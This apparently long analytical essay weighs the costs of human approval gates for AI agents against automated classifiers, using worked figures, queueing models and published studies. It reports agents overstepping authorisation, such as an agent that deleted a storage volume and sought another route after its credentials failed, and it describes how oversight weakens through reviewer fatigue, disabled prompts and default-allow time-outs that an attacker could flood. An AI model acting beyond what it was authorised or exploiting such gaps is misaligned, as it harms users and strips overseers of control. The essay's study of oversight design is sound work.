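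In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader dismissed it without scrolling down, which the system allowed. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million two years later.

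Some of Citigroup's controls blocked trades in a way the trader could not override. These controls stopped $255 billion of the order without needing anyone's attention.

### The incentive to look

The example company's 80 daily requests take four hours to read at three minutes each. A harmful one arrives every 25 days, so a reviewer reads for about 100 hours per harmful request. Those hours cost the company $10,000, and approving the harmful request would cost it $50,000, so it wants every request read properly. But the reviewer gets none of the money saved, and colleagues waiting for an approval complain immediately. If the agent improved until only one action in 10,000 was harmful, the reviewer would read for 500 hours per harmful request and have even less reason to read carefully.

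*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. An employer can let either an AI or an employee decide, but the employee must make an effort to learn which choice is best. When the employer needs that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision to the employee and to spend less on making the AI reliable. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains that a better AI can even leave the firm worse off if people respond by becoming less attentive.

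An experiment with recruiters supports this. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse assessments. Harvard D3 reports that those with the weaker AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. The temptation to stop checking is presumably stronger when reviewing an AI agent's actions, because most approval requests are plainly fine, whereas every résumé requires a judgement call.

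Seeded errors help keep reviewers attentive by making the agent look less reliable, without causing any accidents. No company would make its agent worse for this purpose.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work all day no longer does that work, and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 among operators of automated plants, who had to take over in the situations they had least practice with. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on user approvals may make this worse, because a tired reviewer's approval counts as a success and rewards explanations that are easy to skim.

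They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects authorisation at every step. That seems right, but much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. No one knows how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skills, but the loss could be expensive. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the gap between advanced and intermediate programmers was 18 percentage points, and a fall of that size in the catch rate would cost the example company $360 a day.

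### When users switch the gate off

Rubber-stamping prompts is tedious, so many users of coding agents automate some of their approvals. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had handwritten an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

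Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule also permits almost everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes anyone who once stopped the prompts for a harmless command. The clearest sign that users avoid the prompts is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

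Reviewers can refuse only the actions that reach the gate. When someone switches the gate off, its catch rate is zero, however well the reviewers did in tests. If a quarter of the example company's 80 irreversible actions skipped the gate, reviewers who catch 39.4% of the harmful actions they see would stop 29.6% of all harmful actions. The company would gain $207 a day from the gate instead of $276.

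Switching off a review gate saves money when reviewers approve everything without reading. They catch nothing, just as if the gate were off, but the company still pays for the delay and the reviewers' time. A manager can at least find a bypass in the settings. Forcing everyone to turn the prompts back on, without reducing their number, could easily lead reviewers to approve without reading, which the settings won't show.

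### How many requests one person can handle

Sending more actions to a reviewer could make an organisation less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by a coding agent. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a person and lets the others run. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run without review but tires the reviewer.

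The simulated reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews, is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Each review after that lowers their reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until it reaches a floor, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but their chance of catching one falls to 50% by the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

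| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who checked every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while a reviewer who checked only 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Because the guard skipped some reviews, the reviewer was less tired for the rest.

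But Turan chose the shape and numbers of the fatigue curve rather than measuring them, and acknowledges that the result follows from them. The other conditions are also very different from a normal working day. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, and in the simulation a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and a tired one never recovers. The simulation is good evidence that extra reviews can do harm if attention declines steeply enough, but it doesn't show how many reviews real people can do before more become harmful.

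Turan also points out that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that escalated 26% kept the reviewer fresh until about 100 harmless requests. These figures depend on the same assumed curve.

### Adding a second approver

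A common response to a missed error is to require another signature. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of harmful actions, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them refuses is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25.4%.

That is nearly double the original catch rate, but the cost doubles too, from $6.40 to $12.80 per action, which raises the break-even catch rate to about 51%. The example company would lose $517 a day instead of $240. Even if the second reviewer worked for free, the pair's catch rate would still be just below the original break-even rate of 25.6%.

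A second review of an action with an expected loss of $25 costs more than it saves, even with better reviewers. The second reviewer helps only when the first one misses something, so if both have the same catch rate d, the second prevents d(1 − d)pL of loss. Because d(1 − d) is at most 0.25, when d is 50%, the second review saves no more than $6.25 and costs $6.40. For the eight riskiest actions, with an expected loss of $160, a second review saves about $19 even at a catch rate of 13.6%.

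All of this assumes that the two reviewers miss things independently, which is optimistic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on pairs as mixed. If the second reviewer notices only what the first one notices, the company pays for two reviews and the catch rate stays at 13.6%.

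Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders shows how three people can make the same mistake. In August 2020, the bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they needed to change three settings in the loan software. They changed only one, and all three believed that was enough.

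More careful reading might not have helped, because each reviewer checked the settings and thought they were correct. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but according to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling, the warning didn't give the amount, and everyone expected an interest payment to go out. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and an appeals court didn't rule in Citibank's favour until September 2022. A third approver shown only the intended amount and the amount about to leave would have had a much better chance of stopping the payment.

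### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Sending reviewers fewer requests is the remedy with the most support. In Ancker's study, clinicians became less likely to respond to reminders as they received more of them, and the low-prevalence studies suggest that removing harmless requests helps people notice the harmful ones. At the example company, reviewing only the eight riskiest actions would cut the daily reading from four hours to 24 minutes. If every accident costs $50,000, the expected loss of $160 per action means that about one in 310 of these actions is harmful, compared with one in 2,000 when reviewers read everything. Harmful actions would still be so rare that reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them than they would in a test full of errors. But this remedy saves money even if the catch rate doesn't improve.

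The company has to choose which approval requests to drop based on how much loss the actions could cause. When users choose, they tend to turn off the requests that interrupt them most, which is how a settings file ends up with a rule that lets the agent run any Python code without approval.

Another way to ask reviewers less often is to have them approve one plan for each whole task. If the company's 80 irreversible actions belonged to 20 tasks, a reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each plan for the same wages as three minutes on each action. Claude Code users refused 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage with them. But an agent may not keep to its plan, and reviewers may not check whether it did.

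Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found this habit in interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers worked hard on plans with their agents but rarely watched the agents carry them out. Several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One read the plan and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Some also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary.

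Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which makes skipping the middle less risky. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is reasonable for ordinary code but not for irreversible actions. The PocketOS deletion shows why, since no sensible plan for fixing a login problem would have included deleting a storage volume. Plan approval also needs a rule that the agent must stop and ask before any irreversible action the plan did not mention.

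Clearer requests ought to help with cases like that one and Revlon. A reviewer learns very little from "Delete volume" followed by a string of characters, but "Permanently delete the live customer database, including its backups" would make most people stop. The software has to work out these consequences from the system itself, because an agent that has mistaken a live volume for a test one will describe it as a test one. Clearer requests have less experimental support than you might expect. The redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers, and Citigroup's 711 messages show that adding text can hide the line that matters. Still, each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth $7,300 a year to the example company, so a clear statement of the target and the amount doesn't have to work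 very well to pay for itself.

Rotation and breaks only address tiredness. Under Turan's assumed curve, one person reviewing 80 requests in a row would catch about 65% of the harmful ones, while two people taking 40 each would catch 94%. But in Anthropic's measurements, testers caught too few dangerous commands even early in a session, so a company that kept similar reviewers always fresh would still lose $172 a day. Rotation is worthwhile where fresh reviewers do well and tired ones don't, which a company can check by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift.

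Slowing people down has done badly in laboratory tests, though the idea is popular. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forced delays and paired searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. A countdown before the "approve" button becomes active will probably annoy reviewers without helping them catch more errors.

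Seeded errors are the workplace version of the remedy that did help. Becker and colleagues scattered extra targets through a search task and told people after each one whether they had found it. In an experiment with 32 students, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and feedback alone did not explain it. In another of their experiments, people searched for two kinds of target, and detection did not improve for the kind that never appeared among the extra ones. So a company that seeds only database deletions shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting fraudulent payments.

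Cost is the main difficulty. The students saw one extra target for every three ordinary displays. At the same rate, the example company would need about 27 seeded requests a day, which would cost $135 in reviewers' time. Raising the catch rate by 7.6 percentage points would save $152 a day, leaving only $17 to write the requests. Reviewers who start from a lower catch rate may improve more than the students did, so a trial on the riskiest actions could be worth the money. The 72 seeded errors used to measure a catch rate over six months are too few to make harmful requests seem more common to reviewers.

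Seeding may be worthwhile even if it leads to more false refusals. Chen and Howe compared pairs of searchers with single searchers who saw many seeded targets, keeping the workload equal. In their more realistic experiment, the single searchers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But a false alarm in breast screening frightens a patient and leads to further tests, while a false refusal costs the example company $40, and its reviewers should be refusing on mild suspicion anyway.

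Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A gate should explain a missed seeded error immediately, but it shouldn't tell reviewers they were right after each routine approval.

These remedies give reviewers little reason to be careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that penalize careful checking and not letting people approve actions they benefit from. Developers who approve their own agent's commands have this conflict of interest, because every refusal delays their work. Assigning the riskiest requests to someone else removes the conflict, but that person has to be available when the agent requests approval.

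## Staffing the review queue as agents do more

Reviewer hours grow in proportion to requests, because each request takes about as long to read no matter how many arrive that day. The example company's 80 daily requests take four hours at three minutes each. If its agents do ten times as much work and the share of irreversible actions stays the same, 800 requests will take 40 hours a day. Someone who reviews for six productive hours a day can answer 120 requests, so the company will need about seven reviewers.

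The cost of running the agents needn't grow like that. Suppose each action costs 10 cents in computing today, or $1,000 a day for 10,000 actions. If the price falls to one cent while the volume grows tenfold, the company still pays $1,000 a day for its agents, but its daily spending on reviewers' time rises from $400 to $4,000. Review then makes up 80% of the combined bill, up from 29%.

The loss that reviewers prevent also grows tenfold, so volume alone doesn't change the break-even catch rate. But busier reviewers take longer to answer, and that delay does change it.

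### How long an agent waits for a decision

A reviewer with 80 requests is busy for half of an eight-hour day, but the requests don't arrive neatly every six minutes. Sometimes several come together, and all but the first have to wait. The simplest model of such a queue makes these assumptions:

- One reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive.
- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
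- Most reviews are short and a few are long, in a pattern that statisticians call an exponential distribution.
- Every request waits until the reviewer answers it, and work arrives more slowly than the reviewer can do it.

Let s be the average review time, u the utilisation (the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up) and W the average time from request to decision. A new request waits for its own review and for those of the requests ahead of it. Each of these takes s on average, even the one already under way, because with exponential review times the minutes already spent are no guide to the minutes remaining. If a requests arrive per minute and each stays for W minutes, a new request finds an average of a × W others there. So

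W = s + aWs.

Since a × s is the utilisation, W = s + uW, which gives

W = s / (1 − u).

The example company's original $1 for delay is six minutes at $10 per hour of waiting. Putting longer waits into the break-even formula gives this:

| Requests a day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Cost of delay per request | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 6 minutes | $1.00 | 25.6% |
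| 128 | 80% | 15 minutes | $2.50 | 31.6% |
| 144 | 90% | 30 minutes | $5.00 | 41.6% |
| 152 | 95% | 60 minutes | $10.00 | 61.6% |
| 160 | 100% | Grows without limit | – | – |

At 144 requests a day, the reviewer still has 48 minutes free, but the gate, with a catch rate of 39.4%, has gone from gaining $276 a day to losing $79. It earns the most, about $315 a day, at roughly 106 requests. Beyond that, each extra request costs more by delaying the others than reviewing it saves. These figures are generous because they assume a constant catch rate, and approval fatigue tends to lower it.

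Assuming an eight-hour day is also generous. If the reviewer manages only six productive hours, 80 requests a day mean 67% utilisation, and the most they can handle is 120. However, the formula describes a queue that has been running for a long time. If the reviewer starts every morning with no backlog, waits usually won't be as long as those at the bottom of the table.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general model in which review times can follow any pattern. The average wait before a review begins is

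u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s,

where v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The simple model has v = 1, which is also the value if 90% of reviews take two minutes and 10% take 12. If every review took exactly three minutes, v would be zero and requests would wait half as long. But suppose 95% take one minute and 5% take 41 minutes. The average is still three minutes, yet the time to a decision at 90% utilisation rises from 30 minutes to more than two hours. A reviewer who stops to investigate a difficult request holds up all the easy ones behind it, so it helps to have a second person who can take over the difficult ones.

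### Why busy reviewers check less

When a reviewer receives 144 requests a day, the average time to a decision is 30 minutes. Spending 15 seconds longer on each request raises that average to 130 minutes, while spending 30 seconds less lowers it to 10.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be rational as the review queue grows, because time spent on one piece of AI output delays everything behind it. A reviewer who wants to minimise total cost then examines only the riskier items and spends less time even on those. In the same model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus the expected time spent correcting missed errors is less than the time people would need to do the work themselves. For example, if a job takes 30 minutes by hand, a 10-minute review doesn't help when one job in five later needs two hours of repairs, because the average comes to 34 minutes.

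Code review provides data on what happens in practice when work arrives faster than people can review it. In many teams, a colleague reviews each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) before it is merged into the main project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

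Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total. The typical reviewer left written comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

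AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. Yet the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and bug fixes after AI-written changes were no more common than expected. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, with no limits on spending for coding tools. Most bad code changes can be undone, so a low rate of reversals offers only weak reassurance about irreversible actions such as deleting databases.

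Public data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, are much less consistent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, puts the agent-written share at 54.5% for July and August 2026, based on only 268 pull requests in established projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no outside review or comment.

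Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. An organisation has to settle the same question before it measures its own review gate.

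Some of the review load comes from badly prepared requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience. Most did not object to AI-written code as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence that it worked and someone responsible for it afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. This suggests that a company could improve an approval gate inexpensively by requiring the agent's owner to provide the target, the purpose and the state of the backups with each request. If that cut a review from three minutes to two, the average time to decide each of 144 requests would fall from 30 minutes to five, and the break-even catch rate would fall from 41.6% to about 18%. The company would have to check that reviewers still caught as much.

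### Sharing the queue and interrupting other work

With 800 requests a day, the company's seven reviewers would be busy for 40 of their 42 productive hours, a utilisation of about 95%. If each had a separate queue, the average time to a decision would be 63 minutes and the break-even catch rate 64%. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, models several reviewers working from one queue. Under that model, the average time would fall to about 11 minutes and the break-even rate to 29%. A shared queue is faster because no request waits behind one busy reviewer while another is free. But it works only if every reviewer can judge every request competently, which is hard to arrange when some requests concern databases and others payments.

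The example so far also assumes that reviewers can switch between requests and their other work at no cost. Suppose instead that each interruption costs five minutes of lost concentration, or $8.33. For the original 80 requests, there are at least three ways to organise the work:

| How the reviewer works | Cost per request, including false refusals | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops other work for each request | $14.73 | 59% |
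| Answers about five requests every half hour | $11.07 | 44% |
| Does nothing but review, and is idle half the day | $11.40 | 46% |

Answering in batches reduces interruptions but makes agents wait about 24 minutes on average. At a catch rate of 39.4%, none of the three approaches pays for itself on the average action. Review does pay for itself on the eight riskiest actions, which have an expected loss of $160 each, because their break-even catch rate is only about 9% even if every one interrupts somebody.

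### Nights, weekends and time-outs

Agents can work overnight, when few reviewers are working. If requests arrive evenly through the week and reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, the average request waits about 15 hours. At $10 an hour, that wait costs $152, six times the expected loss from not reviewing the action. Waiting overnight may cost less than that if nobody needs the result before morning.

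Paying someone $100 an hour to sit by the queue all week would cost $16,800, or $30 for each of the 560 weekly requests. That also exceeds the $25 expected loss, before counting anything the reviewer misses. A person on call, paid less to be available and woken only for the riskiest requests, is more plausible. The agents could also save their irreversible actions for working hours, but these would pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, gives the standard arithmetic:

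new backlog = old backlog + new work − capacity,

or zero if that is negative. Over a weekend, the example company would collect 213 requests, nearly 11 hours of reading. Another hour and twenty minutes' worth would arrive during Monday. A single reviewer working a full eight hours would end Monday four hours behind and catch up only at the end of Tuesday.

A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. Refusing by default costs $40 for each harmless action, and nearly all actions are harmless. Allowing by default has an expected loss of $10 for an email and $160 for a change to a live database. On these figures, the company should allow unanswered emails and refuse unanswered database changes. An agent also needs instructions to stop when it is refused, or it may look for another way to do the job, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credentials failed.

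Allowing actions by default also weakens review whenever reviewers are busiest. Someone could flood the queue and wait for a malicious action to go through.

For reviews that take place after the agent has acted, *SARC* compares the expected wait for review with the time during which the action can still be undone cheaply. If the wait is longer, the review comes too late to help. This is most likely to happen over a weekend. A reviewer who leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday is away for 64 hours, longer than Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a volume deletion. *SARC* lists four remedies: add reviewers, send them fewer requests, block that type of action entirely, or refuse it by default.

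*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's load in advance and tracking how old the queue is and how many approvals each person gives per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the system slows down, pauses its low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers. This protects the reviewers' attention but reduces the agents' output. At the example company, one action in 125 needs approval, so a reviewer who can answer 160 requests a day limits the agents to 20,000 actions a day, however many agents the company runs. The queue eventually stops growing, because an agent waiting for approval makes no new requests. By then every agent is waiting, and the company is paying for computing capacity it can't use.

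### How the choice of agent affects staffing

The number of reviewers a company needs also depends on how well its agent can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system read a patient's records, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through, and the rest counted as going to a clinician.

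If e is the share of cases that people review, a the accuracy of the answers that go through and h the share of reviewed cases that people get right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − e)a + eh.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, requiring statistical evidence that reliability was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 more audits for clinicians to read in every 1,000. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better, so its answers that skipped review were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst. It gave only five different confidence values across all its answers, and no threshold met the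 target without sending every case to a person.

Nobody measured the clinicians' performance. The calculation assumes they get 90% of reviewed cases right. Lowering that to 80% raised the average share needing review from 53.0% to 76.3%, across 16 systems and 31 reliability targets. In 311 of the 496 combinations, people then had to review everything. Worse reviewers therefore mean more reviewing, at least when the organisation has to reach a fixed target. (A company that only wants to minimise costs may do the opposite and close the gate down.)

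The 80% and 90% aren't comparable with the catch rates of 13.6% and 39.4% from earlier tests, because a reviewer who approved every answer without reading it would still be "right" whenever the agent was. The 76% reliability target is also very low for irreversible actions. It allows almost a quarter of outcomes to be wrong, while the example company's agents already avoid harm 99.95% of the time. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases.

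Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, put the cost of review and the cost of errors into one equation for a process with many steps. In simplified notation, the expected cost of a case is

C = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × H + λ × E.

T is the number of steps, and c_A is the cost of a step the agent handles. H is the number of steps that go to a person, each costing c_H instead. E is the number of mistakes in unreviewed steps, and λ is the cost of each mistake. Loosening the rule for when the agent must ask a person lowers H and raises E, so the company can't set its staffing budget and its tolerance for mistakes separately.

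Researchers tested a simulated agent on a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases. The agent learned from the earliest 80% of cases and then predicted each next step in the rest. It passed a step to a person if the situation was rare, involved a lot of money or had too many plausible next steps. Loosening that last condition cut the number of human decisions per case from 3.02 to 1.90, but the share of cases completed without a mistake fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. If each human decision costs $5, the looser rule saves $5.60 per case, which outweighs the extra mistakes only if a case with a mistake costs less than about $54.

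These error figures are rough because they count any step that differed from what the company's staff had done as a mistake, and the calculation assumes that people are always right. The records are more informative about how often work stops. Under the strictest rule reported for the full records, the agent could handle 53.3% of steps alone but only 7.1% of cases from start to finish. Nearly all cases left to run overnight would therefore be waiting for somebody in the morning, though a company told that its agent can do half the steps unaided might expect half the cases to be finished.

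### Whether checking will get cheaper

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will get worse throughout the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

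More computing power doesn't reduce any of these. As automation gets cheaper, there are more tasks that an agent can do for less than a person but that nobody can afford to check.

Firms will automate many of those tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. If the example company's customers bear half of each $50,000 loss and the company ignores their half, its expected loss falls to $12.50 per action and its break-even catch rate is 51%. With reviewers who catch 39.4%, it would remove a gate that saves the company and its customers a combined $276 a day. Catalini and colleagues add that experience comes from doing the work, so handing junior jobs to agents also reduces the future supply of people who can check the agents.

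The paper partly allows for the objection that AI makes checking cheaper too. It predicts better tools for summarising what agents have done, and it reclassifies any check that becomes measurable, such as an automatic software test, as work a machine can do. That makes its main claim partly true by definition, since the only verification left to people is what nobody has automated. The claim is also purely theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how fast the part left to people is shrinking.

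Its stronger objection is that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots and so give false confidence. The evidence is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most of the code and reversals didn't increase. But *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. In 60.2% of the 98 pull requests that were reviewed only by AI and closed without merging, no more than 30% of the comments were useful. The gap in merge rates may partly reflect which pull requests people chose to review, but comments that are mostly unhelpful don't save a reviewer much time.

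Staffing needs depend on how much time a tool saves per review. A tool that cut the example company's reviews from three minutes to two would raise one reviewer's limit from 160 requests a day to 240, but ten times the current volume would still take almost 27 hours of reading a day. To handle that volume with the same staff, the company would have to keep most requests from reaching a person.

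## Comparing human approval with automated review, undo, delay and sampling

An automated reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can handle most of those requests instead of people. It costs cents per action and isn't affected by fatigue. A company can also limit the damage without review by keeping backups, delaying actions, capping payments or giving the agent fewer permissions. It can compare these options by adding the cost of each one to the loss it fails to prevent. Doing nothing costs the example company $25 per irreversible action. A gate whose reviewers catch 39.4% of harmful actions costs $21.55, with $6.40 for review and $15.15 for the accidents they miss.

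### Anthropic's classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's automated reviewer as of March 2026. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since version control can reverse a bad edit. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether each one may run.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt, and an action that passes runs immediately. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The slow reasoning therefore runs only on the few actions that looked doubtful. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it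 to make a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on L. If a false block costs the example company $40, the first stage alone would cost $3.40 per action in false blocks and leave $1.65 of expected loss, for a total of $5.05, compared with $4.41 for both stages. But for the company's eight riskiest daily actions, with an expected loss of $160 each, the first stage alone costs about $14 per action and both stages cost about $27. A company that builds its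 own automated reviewer should make it stricter where accidents are expensive.

A false block often costs much less than $40, because the classifier gives the agent a reason for the block and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. This strengthens the case for a strict setting, up to a point. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a classifier that blocked too much would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove.

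If each check costs two cents in computing, the total with both stages is $4.43 per action. The company is then about $1,646 a day better off than with no review, compared with $276 for the human gate with a 39.4% catch rate.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the 52 cases through employees refusing an action or someone flagging it later. The 0.4% false-positive rate covers tool calls of every kind, but the classifier's rules target destructive and irreversible actions, so it probably blocks harmless irreversible ones more often. Even if it blocked 10% of them, the total cost would be about $8.27 per action, still far below that of the human gate.

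Anthropic's August 2026 results are more favourable to automated review. In the trial with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the planted commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic examined, the rate of serious unintended harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval, and the gap held at every level of severity. But auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users may have differed from the others in experience or in the work they did. The comparison is decent evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval, but weaker evidence for the size of the difference.

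The classifier can miss fewer attacks when it has more context. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, in which a separate agent, instead of the user, answers requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

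- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Most of the reduction in human work comes from approving requests automatically, but the sandbox had already made more than 90% of the actions safe enough to skip review.

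OpenAI's Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. At that rate, the example company would still have an expected loss of about $2.40 per action. OpenAI generated its test cases, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions, so this result isn't evidence that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

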